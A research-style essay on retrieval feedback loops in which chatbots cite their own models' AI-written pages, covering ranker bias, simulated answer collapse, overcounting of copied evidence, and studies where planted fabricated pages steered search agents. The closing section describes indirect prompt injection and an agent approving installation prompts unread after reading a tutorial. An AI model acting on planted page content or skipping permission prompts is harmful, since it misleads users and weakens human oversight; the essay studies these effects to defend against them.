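The number of sources matters almost as much, because an agent that reads fifty pages has many more chances to come across its model's text. Reading many sources can also offset a low AI-written share. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, ChatGPT cited 14.7 sources per answer, 7.3% of them AI-written. Gemini's figures are by coincidence the reverse, 7.3 sources and 14.7%. With *m* at 30%, each has a 28% chance of citing at least one page written by its own model. If ChatGPT cited only the 2.0 pages per answer reported in *What Drives AI Citations?*, its chance would be about 4%. All these figures are lower when some answers involve no search. If 15.6% of answers skip it, as in Strauss and colleagues' data, the 39% falls to 33%.

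The formula also assumes that each source is an independent draw with the same chance of being own-model text, but such text probably clusters by topic. Suppose it still makes up 4.8% of all sources but appears only in the sources for one question out of ten, where its share is 48%. Nearly every answer to those questions then draws on at least one own-model page and the other answers draw on none, so the overall chance is only about 10%. Any variation between questions in the share of own-model text lowers the chance below 39% if the average share stays the same. But each affected answer draws on almost five own-model pages out of ten on average, whereas independent draws would usually give one or two.

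Two systems with the same average exposure can carry very different risks. When the number of own-model pages among ten retrieved pages rises from one to five, the number of other pages the model can compare them with falls from nine to five. A provider that measures own-model exposure should therefore publish how many answers had one such page among their sources, how many had several, and how many had a majority.

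## Simulating repeated retrieval of a model's own answers

Outsiders can't watch a chatbot retrieve its own text over months, so researchers simulate the process by repeatedly using a model's answers as sources for its next ones. How well the results apply to the web depends on how closely the simulation matches real search, including how search engines rank pages.

### How ranking changes the AI-written share

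In the study by Yu and colleagues, AI-written articles made up 67% of the pool but about 80% of the top results. The researchers added these articles one at a time over twenty rounds, so their figures also show when the gap between the two shares opened.

| Articles added | Pool share | Exposure share (BM25) | Exposure share (language-model ranker) | AI-written share of cited pages (BM25) | AI-written share of cited pages (language-model ranker) |
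|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 43% | 45% | 56% | 53% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% | 76% | 77% | 79% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% | 80% | 87% | 82% |

After five rounds, fifteen pages competed for ten places. On average, BM25 selected 4.3 of the five articles but only 5.7 of the ten original pages.

Some of this advantage was deserved, since a model acting as judge rated 67% of the articles correct, against 52% of the original pages. A different model wrote each article by merging several of the original pages, which were already Google's top results, and was instructed to include their most distinctive keywords. The articles' higher ratings help explain why the accuracy of the final answers held steady while most of the pages behind them became AI-written.

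The experiment also tested own-model text, although the paper doesn't present it that way. The same small model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the articles, generated the answers and served as the language-model ranker. When it was told to write articles with plausible errors instead, those articles took 14% to 24% of the top ten places in BM25's rankings but never made up more than 0.5% of the pages that the answers cited. GPT-5-nano did not accept false text merely because it had written it. The test was fairly easy, however, because each question still had its ten original pages, about half of them correct, and GPT-5-nano had inserted the errors on instruction. Rejecting a mistake would be harder if it came from a gap in the model's own knowledge, on a topic with few other pages.

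Answer accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6% with BM25 and the error-filled articles. Yu and colleagues treat this as harm, but much of the fall could be noise, because accuracy also varied between 66.6% and 69.0% with the language-model ranker, which let almost none of these articles through.

### Whether neural rankers favour AI-written text as such

Neural rankers convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers and rank passages by how well the lists match. In 2023 Sunhao Dai and colleagues reported that these rankers place AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. They called this source bias. If all neural rankers had this bias, any AI-written page would have an advantage in search regardless of its content.

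Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result, but noticed that all the rankers involved had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. So they looked at rankers before this training. On a set of scientific claims, a ranker called Contriever put the human version of a relevant passage first for 27.7% of queries and the AI version first for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Before this training, another ranker, E5, strongly favoured AI text on the scientific claims and human text on general questions.

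In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of 13 neural rankers on 14 collections that pair human passages with AI versions. The five rankers trained on relevance labels like those in MS MARCO favoured the AI versions in all 70 comparisons, 61 of them statistically significant. Results for general-purpose rankers were mixed. GTE, for example, favoured AI text on 13 collections, while BCE favoured human text on 12. Three rankers that had learned without relevance labels shifted towards AI text after the researchers trained them on MS MARCO.

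The preference in the first group is consistent but usually small. Huang and colleagues score it from −1, when AI passages take all of the top five places, to +1, when human passages do. The median of the 70 scores is about −0.08, which means that AI passages make up half of each collection but hold about 54% of the top five places, with higher places counting for more. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, AI-written articles made up half of the pool and took 68% to 76% of the top ten. The two measures differ, but the comparison suggests that most of the AI-written articles' advantage in Yu and colleagues' experiment came from their content and keywords.

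Both 2026 papers trace the preference to training data, but they disagree about what the rankers learn from it. Huang and colleagues found that passages people marked as relevant were more predictable to a language model, and that AI text is also more predictable than human text. A ranker could therefore learn to treat predictable wording as a sign of relevance. But the correlation between predictability and ranking score was never stronger than 0.033, so predictability explains only about a thousandth of the variation in scores. Xion and Nejdl found that predictability matched relevance about as often as expected by chance. Predictability is probably at most a small part of the explanation. Huang and colleagues did reduce the preference, either by balancing features such as predictability in the training data or by removing part of the ranker's number lists.

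According to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), earlier tests found that keyword rankers favour human text in some cases and AI text in others, so an operator has to test the ranker the system uses. Xion and Nejdl found that training a ranker on AI-written passages gave it a pronounced preference for AI text. Search companies that train rankers on recent web pages may therefore unintentionally strengthen this preference over time.

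### Three ways to feed a model its own answers

Druck and Smith simulated the whole cycle. For 1,019 questions, they saved the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews cited. In each round, a model answered a question ten times from the pages in its context. The same model then expanded one or more of the answers into online articles, with an instruction not to change the answer, and the articles became available as sources in the next round. The researchers ran three simulations, which differed in what happened to the original pages.

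- *Replace All* swaps every page after each round for articles made from the latest ten answers, and runs for ten rounds. It is the retrieval counterpart of training a model repeatedly on its own output.
- *Replace One* swaps one original page for one article per round. By round 10 no original page is left, and the simulation continues to round 20.
- *Search* removes nothing. It adds one article per round to a growing pool for up to 30 rounds, and a search tool picks the ten most relevant passages from the pool each time.

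In Replace All and Replace One, the model always sees its own articles. Search is more realistic because the articles have to compete with the original pages for a place in the context.

Druck and Smith count the answers to a question as collapsed when all ten are essentially the same. For comparison questions, this means that every answer names exactly the same items, whatever the order or wording. For open questions, such as requests for advice, it means that GPT-5.2 classified every pair of answers it checked as paraphrases. To save money, Druck and Smith had it check only ten of the 45 possible pairs, so the test would miss a single differing answer about 8% of the time. They left out factual questions because ten identical correct answers are the desired result.

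### How often the answers collapsed

By the last round, answers had collapsed in 1,216 of the 1,528 runs (79.6%). In 126 runs, about 8%, they had already collapsed in round 1, before the model had seen any of its own articles. The figure of 126 is calculated from the published percentages. The table gives the percentage of questions with collapsed answers in the first and last rounds.

| Simulation | Model | Comparison questions | Open questions |
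|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 3% → 80% | 7% → 69% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% → 92% | 11% → 98% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | 7% → 74% | 8% → 83% |

The last row covers 844 questions, more than half of all the runs, while the other rows cover 105 to 158 each. Collapse occurred with models from all three companies. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rates, but in most comparisons the confidence intervals overlapped. The models also started from different pages, because Druck and Smith gave Gemini and Claude the sources of Google's AI Overviews and gave the GPT models ChatGPT's sources.

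As a control, Druck and Smith ran the rounds without adding any articles written by the model. The answers did not collapse, and varied as much as repeated answers to one question normally do. Asking again for many rounds therefore does not by itself make the answers look alike. They give no figures for the control, so the first-round percentages in the table are the best published baseline.

This control can't show that a model's own authorship causes the collapse, because it adds nothing new to the context. To test that, Druck and Smith would have had to add articles on the same question, written by another model or a person, in each round. They leave a test with another model's articles to future work. They point out that GPTZero classified 39.7% of the original pages for the comparison questions as AI-written, and that only about 3% of those questions had collapsed answers at the start.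 So AI-written pages in general did not cause collapse just by being present. But these were ordinary web pages, not articles written from an answer to the exact question.

Round 2 of Replace One, when one of the five to ten pages the model sees is its own, is probably closest to what a live system might encounter. In that round, answers to 22.8% of the comparison questions had collapsed, up from 3% in round 1. The figure for round 2 of Replace All, where the model had written every page, was 28.7%, so one article produced most of the early effect.

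### One question over ten rounds

The first section used a question about Twitch streamers as an example of Replace One. An example of Replace All is the question "What are the best video games of all time today?" In round 1, the model read the original pages and wrote ten answers. The answers agreed on the first few games and then diverged. All ten included *Red Dead Redemption 2*, but only one included *DOOM*. The model then turned the ten answers into ten articles, which were the only pages it saw in round 2.

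By round 5 every game appeared either in all ten answers or in none. By round 10 more games had disappeared, including *Half-Life*, which all ten answers had named at the start. The answers now listed the same games in the same order, in almost identical wording.

Chance explains part of this. Suppose each new answer includes a game with a probability equal to the share of pages that mention it. A game on one page out of ten then has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being absent from all ten answers in the next round, and after that it can come back only from the model's weights. But chance works slowly on games that about half the answers name. Random copying removes on average only a tenth of the remaining variation per round, so a game named in five of the ten answers in round 1 would still be in some but not all of the answers in round 5 in at least 65% of runs (0.9⁴). In the simulation, every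 game was in either all or none of the round 5 answers.

Another of Druck and Smith's measurements may explain the extra speed. Names generally appeared in a larger share of answers than of pages, and the effect levelled off once about five of the ten pages mentioned a name. A game on half the pages can therefore appear in most of the answers, and then in most of the articles made from them. Rare games drop out by chance, while popular ones quickly become universal. Even so, 7% to 10% of the names that appeared in all the first answers had disappeared by the end.

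Framings narrowed somewhat less on questions whose first answers named many different things. The correlation was modest (−0.34), but it suggests that repeated retrieval narrows framings fastest on topics where the model already names few options.

### Why the model cites its own pages so often

The citation rates given in the first section, 38.9% for the model's own articles and less than 10% for other pages, come from round 2 of Druck and Smith's Replace One simulation. To check whether the model's own articles were simply better, Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score every page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The model's own articles scored higher on most of them, and the largest gap, 1.23 points, was in how directly a page answered the question.

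They then compared only pages with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance. The model cited 38.2% of its own articles in this group and 13.3% of the original pages, a ratio of 2.9. In a regression that held all eight scores fixed, the estimated effect of the model's own authorship was 26 percentage points. AI authorship by itself had no effect. Druck and Smith conclude that the results suggest self-bias, a model's preference for its own output.

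None of the eight scores measures how much a page overlaps with the other pages in the context. In round 2, the model's own article summarizes the answer it just gave from almost the same sources, so it supports nearly every sentence of the next answer. A model could cite such a page often without preferring its own text or style. The controls therefore show only that the advantage doesn't come from the measured qualities.

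In Yu and colleagues' data, GPT-5-nano cited its own articles 1.1 to 1.7 times as often as original pages in the same top ten. Those articles merged several sources but were not made from an answer to the question. In Druck and Smith's simulation, articles made from answers had an advantage of four to five times over the original pages. The experiments used different models and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that restating the previous answer matters more than who wrote the page.

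### What the simulations leave out

The Search simulation adds only the model's own articles to the pool, while on the real web people keep publishing. A question that starts with ten original pages has 29 self-written ones by round 30, which make up 74% of the pool. If one new page from elsewhere appeared for each of the model's own articles, the share would be 43% at that point and could never pass 50%. Druck and Smith left out new pages from elsewhere to avoid adding more assumptions, and argue that the low cost of generating text will raise the AI-written share anyway. That is likely, but much of the new text will come from other models.

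The articles also match the question more closely than real pages usually would, since a blogger would probably ask the model a different question, edit its answer and add an opinion. Live services don't show every user the same ten pages, and differences between sources keep some variety in the answers.

Other choices slowed collapse. Druck and Smith turned answers into full articles because raw answers led to faster collapse, and they kept the search tool's default passage length because longer passages also sped it up. They prompted for longer answers after finding that short ones collapsed quickly. These choices make it less likely that they tuned the simulation to produce a dramatic result.

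Druck and Smith work for Graphite, a search marketing firm with a commercial interest in the conclusion, but they have published their raw data, so others can check the counts. They say they do not prove that such collapse is already happening, and they add that AI companies may already have safeguards, such as filters for near-duplicate pages. The simulation is good evidence that a model's answers narrow when it repeatedly retrieves its own answers as sources, but it does not estimate how often this retrieval happens on live systems.

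### Two simulations with several models

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had already run the cycle with text from several models in one store. Their paper, *Spiral of Silence*, used five models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 200 questions from each of four sets. Each model first answered every question without searching, and the researchers added the answers to the searchable documents. In later rounds, the models searched the documents before answering, and the researchers added the new answers. After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results on all four sets.

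That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because five models adding one document per question in each of ten rounds produce fifty documents per question, enough to fill the entire top 50 with text on exactly that question. Accuracy stayed roughly level, and within a few rounds fewer than 1% of the questions changed from right to wrong or back between rounds. The top results came to repeat the models' correct answers, while for questions the models got wrong, the correct pages dropped out of the top results. In this setting, the loop made existing errors harder to correct but did not create more errors over time.

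When the researchers began with documents that argued for a chosen wrong answer, that answer appeared more often than the right one on two of the four question sets. Later rounds corrected only a few of these cases. The starting text therefore matters more than the number of rounds, at least with models from 2023. The wrong answer appeared least often when BM25 ranked the documents. In another test with BM25, the researchers introduced stronger models as the rounds went on. Accuracy improved, but on one question set the human-written share of the top five results still fell from 78% to 6%.

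A model's own text can also help. In Chen and colleagues' first round, adding the models' answers raised the share of TriviaQA questions with a correct answer in BM25's top five results from 62.5% to 82.0%. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Self-Generated Documents for Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* that combining retrieved documents with some kinds of self-written documents improves answers to knowledge questions.

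Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, studied opinions by giving three small models, from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, a shared store of twenty human-written posts about cryptocurrencies. They repeatedly asked each model for one sentence on the future of Bitcoin. At each step, every model read a random half of the store and added one of its answers. After 60 steps, the models had added 180 texts to the original 20.

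In their first answers, Meta's Llama predicted a stable price of about $30,000, DeepSeek's model named companies that were adopting Bitcoin, and Mistral's mentioned new digital currencies from central banks. At step 60, all three predicted mainstream adoption, institutional integration and a growing user base, with market volatility and security concerns as the risks. The distance between their average answers, measured from numerical representations of the text, fell from about 20 to about 5. The researchers call this convergence neither good nor bad in itself. The later answers would score no worse than the first ones on any accuracy test, even though they had lost all the specific claims.

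Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical version in which each model is a simple probability distribution that shifts towards the texts it reads. They argue that the difference between any two models goes to zero. Their proof is only a sketch, and one step infers that there is no difference because the average difference is zero, although positive and negative differences can cancel out. The computer runs support the claim better.

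In both studies, every model read mostly text by other models, and the results still became more alike, so narrowing does not require a model to have written the text it reads. As in Druck and Smith's study, every text added to the stores answers the exact question the models will face again. On the real web, "best X" pages written to match common chatbot questions come close to this, whichever model wrote them. Neither study tested a live search engine, and Wang and colleagues did not rank the texts.

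### Running a small version on one's own system

An operator can test a system without publishing any articles online. Suppose Quillmere's maintainers want to know whether their documentation agent's answers would narrow if it kept retrieving its own text.

1. Choose about twenty questions that users really ask. Include some on well-covered topics and some on data voids. Save the pages that the agent's own search tool returns for each.
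2. Have the model answer each question ten times from the saved pages. Record every product, package name or piece of advice that each answer contains.
3. Turn one answer into the kind of page that the agent normally publishes, put it in place of one saved page, and ask ten more times. Stop after five rounds.
4. Run the same rounds in three other versions. In the first, replace nothing. In the second, use an article that another company's model wrote from its own answer. In the third, have the same model write the article on a related question, so that it doesn't simply repeat the answer.
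5. Test the ranking separately. Put the saved pages and the new articles into a private search index with the same ranker, if the search tool allows this, and compare the articles' exposure share with their pool share.

Twenty questions, each run in four versions for five rounds with ten answers per round, produce 4,000 answers. Druck and Smith paid $5 or more per question for their longer runs, and much of that went on evaluation calls that can be replaced by counting names.

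The following table shows an invented result for the question "Which Python library should I use to read tide-gauge records?" Each figure is the number of answers, out of ten, that name the library.

| Library | Round 1 | Round 5, nothing replaced | Round 5, other model's articles | Round 5, own articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quillmere | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Library B | 6 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Library C | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
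| Library D | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With the agent's own articles, the answers have collapsed onto two libraries, and Library C has disappeared although four of the first answers named it. The maintainers might easily miss this because every answer names Quillmere. One question proves little, since a name can disappear by chance. But if one question in twenty collapses when nothing is replaced and seven in twenty collapse with the agent's own articles, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty.

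The other versions help identify the cause. If articles from the other company's model narrow the answers just as much, filtering out own-model text won't solve the problem, and the agent needs a wider range of sources. If only the agent's own articles narrow the answers, a filter is worth building. If the articles on related questions have little effect, the danger comes mainly from pages that restate the agent's answer.

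The clearest warning would be a claim that is wrong, or appears in only a few of the first answers, and later appears in all of them. If two of the ten answers in round 1 tell users to run `pip install quillmere-tools`, and all ten do by round 5, the system can turn an occasional error into its standard advice. The maintainers should check round 2 before running the rest, because a single article was often enough in Druck and Smith's runs.

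## Testing whether a returning error looks like independent confirmation

A claim on three websites usually deserves more trust than a claim on one, provided the three authors reached it independently. In a retrieval feedback loop, all three may have taken it from one model, and the agent reading the sites may be another instance of that model.

In the Quillmere example, the command with the invented name `quillmere-tools` can spread from the blogger's tutorial to a help page. Suppose somebody then asks a chatbot for a short guide to tide-gauge software. The chatbot retrieves the tutorial and writes a guide that repeats the command in otherwise different text, and the guide goes online. An instance that now searches for the installation command finds three pages on three sites that agree. The name also seems plausible to the instance because the same weights produced it. These look like four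 separate reasons to believe the name, but they all come from one guess.

### What three agreeing pages are worth

We can calculate the size of the mistake with odds. Suppose an instance starts by giving `quillmere-tools` a 50% chance of being the right name, which is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that an author who looked the name up is three times as likely to publish it if it is right as if it is wrong. Each page by such an author then triples the odds.

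- If three authors checked separately, the odds rise to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 96%.
- If two of the pages copied the third, only one author checked anything. The odds are 3 to 1, or 75%.
- If the one original page only repeats the model's own guess, nobody checked anything. The odds stay at 1 to 1, or 50%.

The last figure stays at 50% because the starting 50% already includes everything the weights contain about the name. Another instance's guess comes from the same weights, so it adds no evidence. An instance that counts the three pages as independent will be 96% sure when it should be 50% sure.

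Many real pages share only part of their evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives an exact formula for reports that partly depend on one source. In this example, each page that triples the odds is right 75% of the time. If the correlation between the pages being right is 0.3, the formula gives odds of about 6 to 1 (86%) for three agreeing pages, compared with 27 to 1 (96%) if the pages were independent. At a correlation of 0.6, the probability is 80%.

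A model's guess can also become somewhat better evidence before it is published. Suppose half of all bloggers run a command before publishing it and correct it if it fails. Every right name is then published unchanged, but only half of the wrong ones are, so seeing a name on a page doubles the odds that it is right, raising the probability from 50% to 67%. If the instance that wrote the tutorial searched first, the page is as good evidence as whatever it found.

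### How often models adopt false text

*ClashEval* (2024), an early benchmark, compared the answers models gave from their weights with the answers they gave after reading a retrieved text. In its tests, GPT-4o replaced its own correct answer with a false one from the text in 61% of cases, Gemini 1.5 in 49%, and Claude Opus in 31%. When the text was right and the model's own answer was wrong, these three models and two others followed the text 84% to 90% of the time, so the same tendency to follow the text also led them to accept corrections. All of these models are now old.

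Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 newer models on 44 requests for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology. A controlled search system gave the agents ten Google results, with up to three replaced by fabricated ones. The researchers counted how often the final answer recommended the fabricated product or service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4%. The average across several kinds of manipulation was 13.4%, and the most effective kind succeeded in 37% of cases.

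GPT-5.4-mini almost never accepted the fabricated pages, which it had also drafted. Yu and colleagues found the same with GPT-5-nano. Both tests were easy because the models had written the falsehoods on instruction. Kawada and Kellis (2026) found in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that models adopt a source's errors more often when those errors match answers the models already find plausible than when equally frequent errors do not. They warn that tests which insert an arbitrary wrong value can miss this effect. Adoption rates measured with fabricated claims may therefore understate how often models adopt their own errors.

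Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested live services by inventing 56 topics, publishing a single page on each, and asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. Pages on new sites that nobody had submitted to a search engine never appeared, and the rate was 42% without them. Of the 149 answers that used the page's content, 73.2% gave no warning about it, so about 22% of all answers passed on an invented claim without a warning.

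ChatGPT's model had generated these pages too. They appeared in 30% of ChatGPT's answers, 33% of Gemini's and 30% of Sonar Pro's, so ChatGPT showed no sign of favouring text from its own model. With 56 topics, the study could have missed a small preference. The services may also differ in how they search.

The three tests counted different things, so the fall from 61% to 13.4% is not a measure of progress. *ClashEval* counted answers that changed, Chen and colleagues counted recommendations, and Guerra and colleagues counted any appearance of the page, including a bare link.

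### Why rare queries are the most exposed

On a rare topic, a model has learned little that could contradict an error, and search finds few other pages. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested how much the model's prior knowledge matters by showing four models short news reports containing false claims and asking whether each claim was true. Some claims were about invented people, and others contradicted facts the models could know. After three identical reports, phi4, a small Microsoft model, accepted 90% of the false claims about invented people but only 24% of those about known facts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 76% and 16%. However, the models also rejected most true updates to known facts.

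The difference comes from how strongly the model's weights already favour the right name. Suppose they favour the right package name for a famous library at odds of 999 to 1. Three pages with a wrong name, wrongly counted as independent, reduce the odds to 999/27, or 37 to 1, so the right name still has a 97% chance. For Quillmere, the same three pages raise the instance's probability for the wrong name from 50% to 96%.

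The evidence on the effect of competing pages is weaker. Guerra and colleagues didn't compare their invented topics with well-covered ones, because the topics would have differed in other ways. One invented claim attached to a heavily covered news story appeared in only one of nine answers. They also cite research that linked the appearance of Kremlin-connected sites in chatbots' answers to data voids rather than to the number of such sites. Both observations fit the arithmetic, but a single case and an indirect report can't establish how much protection extra pages give.

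A model can also reject fabricated sources on one topic and accept them on another. In a side test, Chen and colleagues asked models for add-on skills for AI agents and supplied three fabricated sources for a skill that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini, which had rejected over 99% of the fabricated products, accepted 17 of 18 fabricated skills, and the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none. But in ten cases about one real agent system, with no fabricated sources, it never gave a useful answer, and in eight it denied that the system or its skills were a legitimate option. GPT-5.4-mini may have accepted the fabricated skills because they were a new and obscure subject, like Quillmere, although these requests also differed from the product requests in other ways.

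### What a model does when pages conflict

Suppose the Quillmere maintainers publish a page with the right name, `quillmere-core`, and an instance rightly gives it enough weight to multiply the odds of that name by nine. The three other pages give the wrong name. If they all come from one person who checked, the odds are 9 to 3 for the right name, or 75%. If they come from the model's own guess, the odds are 9 to 1 for the right name, or 90%. But if the instance counts them as three independent sources, the odds are 27 to 9 for the wrong name, even though the instance trusts the official page more than any one of the others.

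Models tend to trust institutional sources more, but repetition can outweigh this. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that a claim repeated by a less credible source could reverse a model's preference. Instructing models to identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility weakened the effect but did not restore the models' original ranking of sources.

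The models that did best in the main test by Chen and colleagues handled conflicting information differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the fabricated results as possibly coordinated and answered from the other results. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average and seemed to rely on its weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched 4.9 times and still recommended the fabricated option in 9.1% of cases. Relying on the weights works for familiar products, but it repeats the error if the error came from the weights, as in a retrieval feedback loop. Further searching helps only if it finds a page with a different origin.

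### Whether newer models notice a shared origin

Metales and colleagues varied the number and wording of the reports each model saw. The table shows the percentage of false claims about invented people that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reports in different words | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
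| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Identical copies of a report greatly increased belief in the claim for the two small models but made no statistically significant difference for either Gemini model. Gemini 2.5 Flash already believed almost any single report, so its belief had little room to rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to follow the note consistently, and it overreacted. A claim with one real source should be as credible as a claim with one report, but the model's belief fell from 64% to zero, and its belief in true claims also fell to zero.

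Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemini 3 Flash. The adoption rate was 39% with one fabricated source, 55% with two distinct ones and 77% with three, while repeating a single source made almost no difference. Kawada and Kellis also report that most models strongly discount exact repetition. Recent models therefore seem to recognise word-for-word copies but often treat different wording as a sign of separate evidence, which is unreliable in a retrieval feedback loop because a claim usually comes back reworded by another instance or a person.

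Shao and colleagues tested the arithmetic separately by giving models six reports from two sources, along with each report's origin and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted three fully dependent reports as 2.9 independent ones. The best current models can therefore discount shared evidence correctly if told where it came from. The experiment did not require them to find that out, and web pages rarely state it.

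The same study tested one remedy, an instruction to count each source only once. It helped Haiku when the reports were fully dependent, but it made Opus and Sol worse when reports from one source still contained separate evidence. Operators should test such an instruction on the model they use before adopting it.

Recognising a shared origin may not be enough either, because a model can identify a cue about a source and still barely change its answer. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) therefore measure separately whether a model can identify the cue and whether the cue changes its choice. Adding a second model as a judge doesn't necessarily help. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an experiment with agents that read one shared feed. Their acceptance of rumours stayed above 50% under both majority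 voting and review by a judge, even though the judge could read the original material.

Removing copies before the model sees them works better in the available tests. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed each judge model one report from every group of detected copies. The share of copied false claims that the judges accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims they accepted fell by an average of at most 4.2 points. This had no effect on reworded copies when the detector compared only the text. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) tests a scheme that records where each claim came from and gives no extra credit for support from the same model family or upstream source. All eight control cases that should have earned no credit earned none, but the test covered the mechanics of the scheme, not whether real sources were independent. *Provenance-Aware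 Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that training a model to respond to new evidence and ignore relayed copies reduced amplification in a simulation.

### Tracing a claim to its origin

Anyone who suspects that an answer rests on returning text can check in four steps. Studies have tested parts of this procedure, but apparently nobody has tested the whole.

1. *Find the earliest page with the claim.* Search for its most distinctive part, here the package name, with several search engines. Then look up each page's first capture in the Internet Archive, or its history if it is in a code repository. A capture shows only that the page existed by that date, and publishers can change the dates they print. If the earliest page is older than the model version, that version did not write it, though an earlier one may have.

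2. *Compare the wording.* Look for shared sentences, then for shared details such as the same sample file or the same unrelated mistake. Text matching found 92% of lightly edited reprints in Metales and colleagues' tests but none of 600 rewrites by three language models. Comparing names, numbers and quotations caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of articles that journalists had written from a common source. A match is good evidence of copying, while the lack of a match is weak evidence of independence.

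3. *Check for an outside source.* This means a record that doesn't depend on any of the pages, such as the package registry, the maintainers' repository or a published measurement. Open it and confirm that it supports the claim. The existence of a package called `quillmere-tools` would not be enough, since anyone can register an unused name.

4. *Repeat the question with search off.* Ask about twenty new instances of the same model, and another twenty with search on. Leave the claim out of the question. "How do I install Quillmere?" is a fair test, but "Is it `quillmere-tools`?" supplies the answer.

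| Result | What it means | How to count the pages |
|---|---|---|
| The pages share wording or unusual details | They probably have one origin | As one source at most |
| The pages share nothing except the claim | They may be independent, or a model may have reworded them | Undecided until the outside check |
| An outside source supports the claim | Somebody can verify it | Rely on that source instead |
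| Wrong in 0 of 20 answers with search off, 15 of 20 with search on | The retrieved pages probably introduced the error | By their origin, if known |
| Wrong in 7 of 20 with search off, 15 of 20 with search on | The weights suggest the error and the pages strengthen it | As no evidence, unless an author checked the claim |
| Wrong in 15 of 20 both times | The test can't show whether the pages had any effect | Undecided until the outside check |

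Twenty answers give only a rough estimate. An error that appears in 14% of answers will be missing from all twenty about 5% of the time.

For Quillmere, the help page shares two sentences with the tutorial, which is older. The guide shares no sentences with either page but uses the same sample file. None of the three pages links to the registry or the repository, and the registry has no package with the name they give. With search off, seven of twenty instances suggest the same name. The three pages therefore most likely repeat one guess, and the instance should ignore them and take the name from the repository.

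### When the weights already contain the error

The search-off check is least useful for errors the model often makes without searching, because different histories can produce the same answers. If fifteen of twenty instances give the wrong name with search off, the model may have invented the name and web pages may have copied it, the model may have learned it from the tutorial in a later round of training, or the model and the blogger may both have picked it up from an older page.

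The operator can ask an older version of the model whose training data ended before the earliest page appeared. If it also gives the wrong name, it didn't learn the name from that page. The operator can also save the search results, remove the suspect pages and ask again with the rest. This shows whether the pages still influence the answers, though not where the error began. Asking another company's model is a weaker check than it seems, because models from different companies can invent the same name, as Churilov found.

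Asking more instances doesn't solve the problem. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) argues mathematically that when agents all judge a question through the same internal representation, no statistic calculated from their answers can tell a correct consensus from a wrong one, and adding agents doesn't remove the errors they share. Two hundred instances would give a more precise estimate of how often the model produces `quillmere-tools`, but checking whether the name is right requires information from outside the group.

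A framing usually can't be checked against anything like the registry that shows whether a package exists. If ten lists of the best tide-gauge libraries all omit the same library, tracing can show that the lists share an origin, but somebody still has to try the libraries to find out whether the missing one belongs.

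## Testing whether retrieved text changes what agents do

The Quillmere tutorial gives the wrong package name and also shows an agent approving installation prompts without reading them. Evaluators can tell whether an instance has picked up that habit only by observing what it does on later, unrelated tasks.

### Three effects that look alike

Suppose an agent reads the tutorial and then approves an installation prompt unread. The page could have caused this in at least three ways.

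- *Following an instruction.* The page contains a command, such as "approve the prompt when it appears", and the agent carries it out. If an attacker planted the command, security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.
- *Imitating an example.* The page contains no command. It shows another agent approving prompts unread, and the reading agent continues the pattern.
- *Taking on a role.* The page describes the model itself, for instance as one that never wastes time on prompts, and the agent acts in line with the description.

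Obeying one command does not count as a disposition, but imitation and role-taking can produce one. A broad command such as "approve all prompts from now on" is harder to classify, because it affects later tasks as a disposition would. Commands and examples also need different remedies, because telling an agent to ignore commands in web pages does nothing about a page that only shows an example.

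### Grok and the name "MechaHitler"

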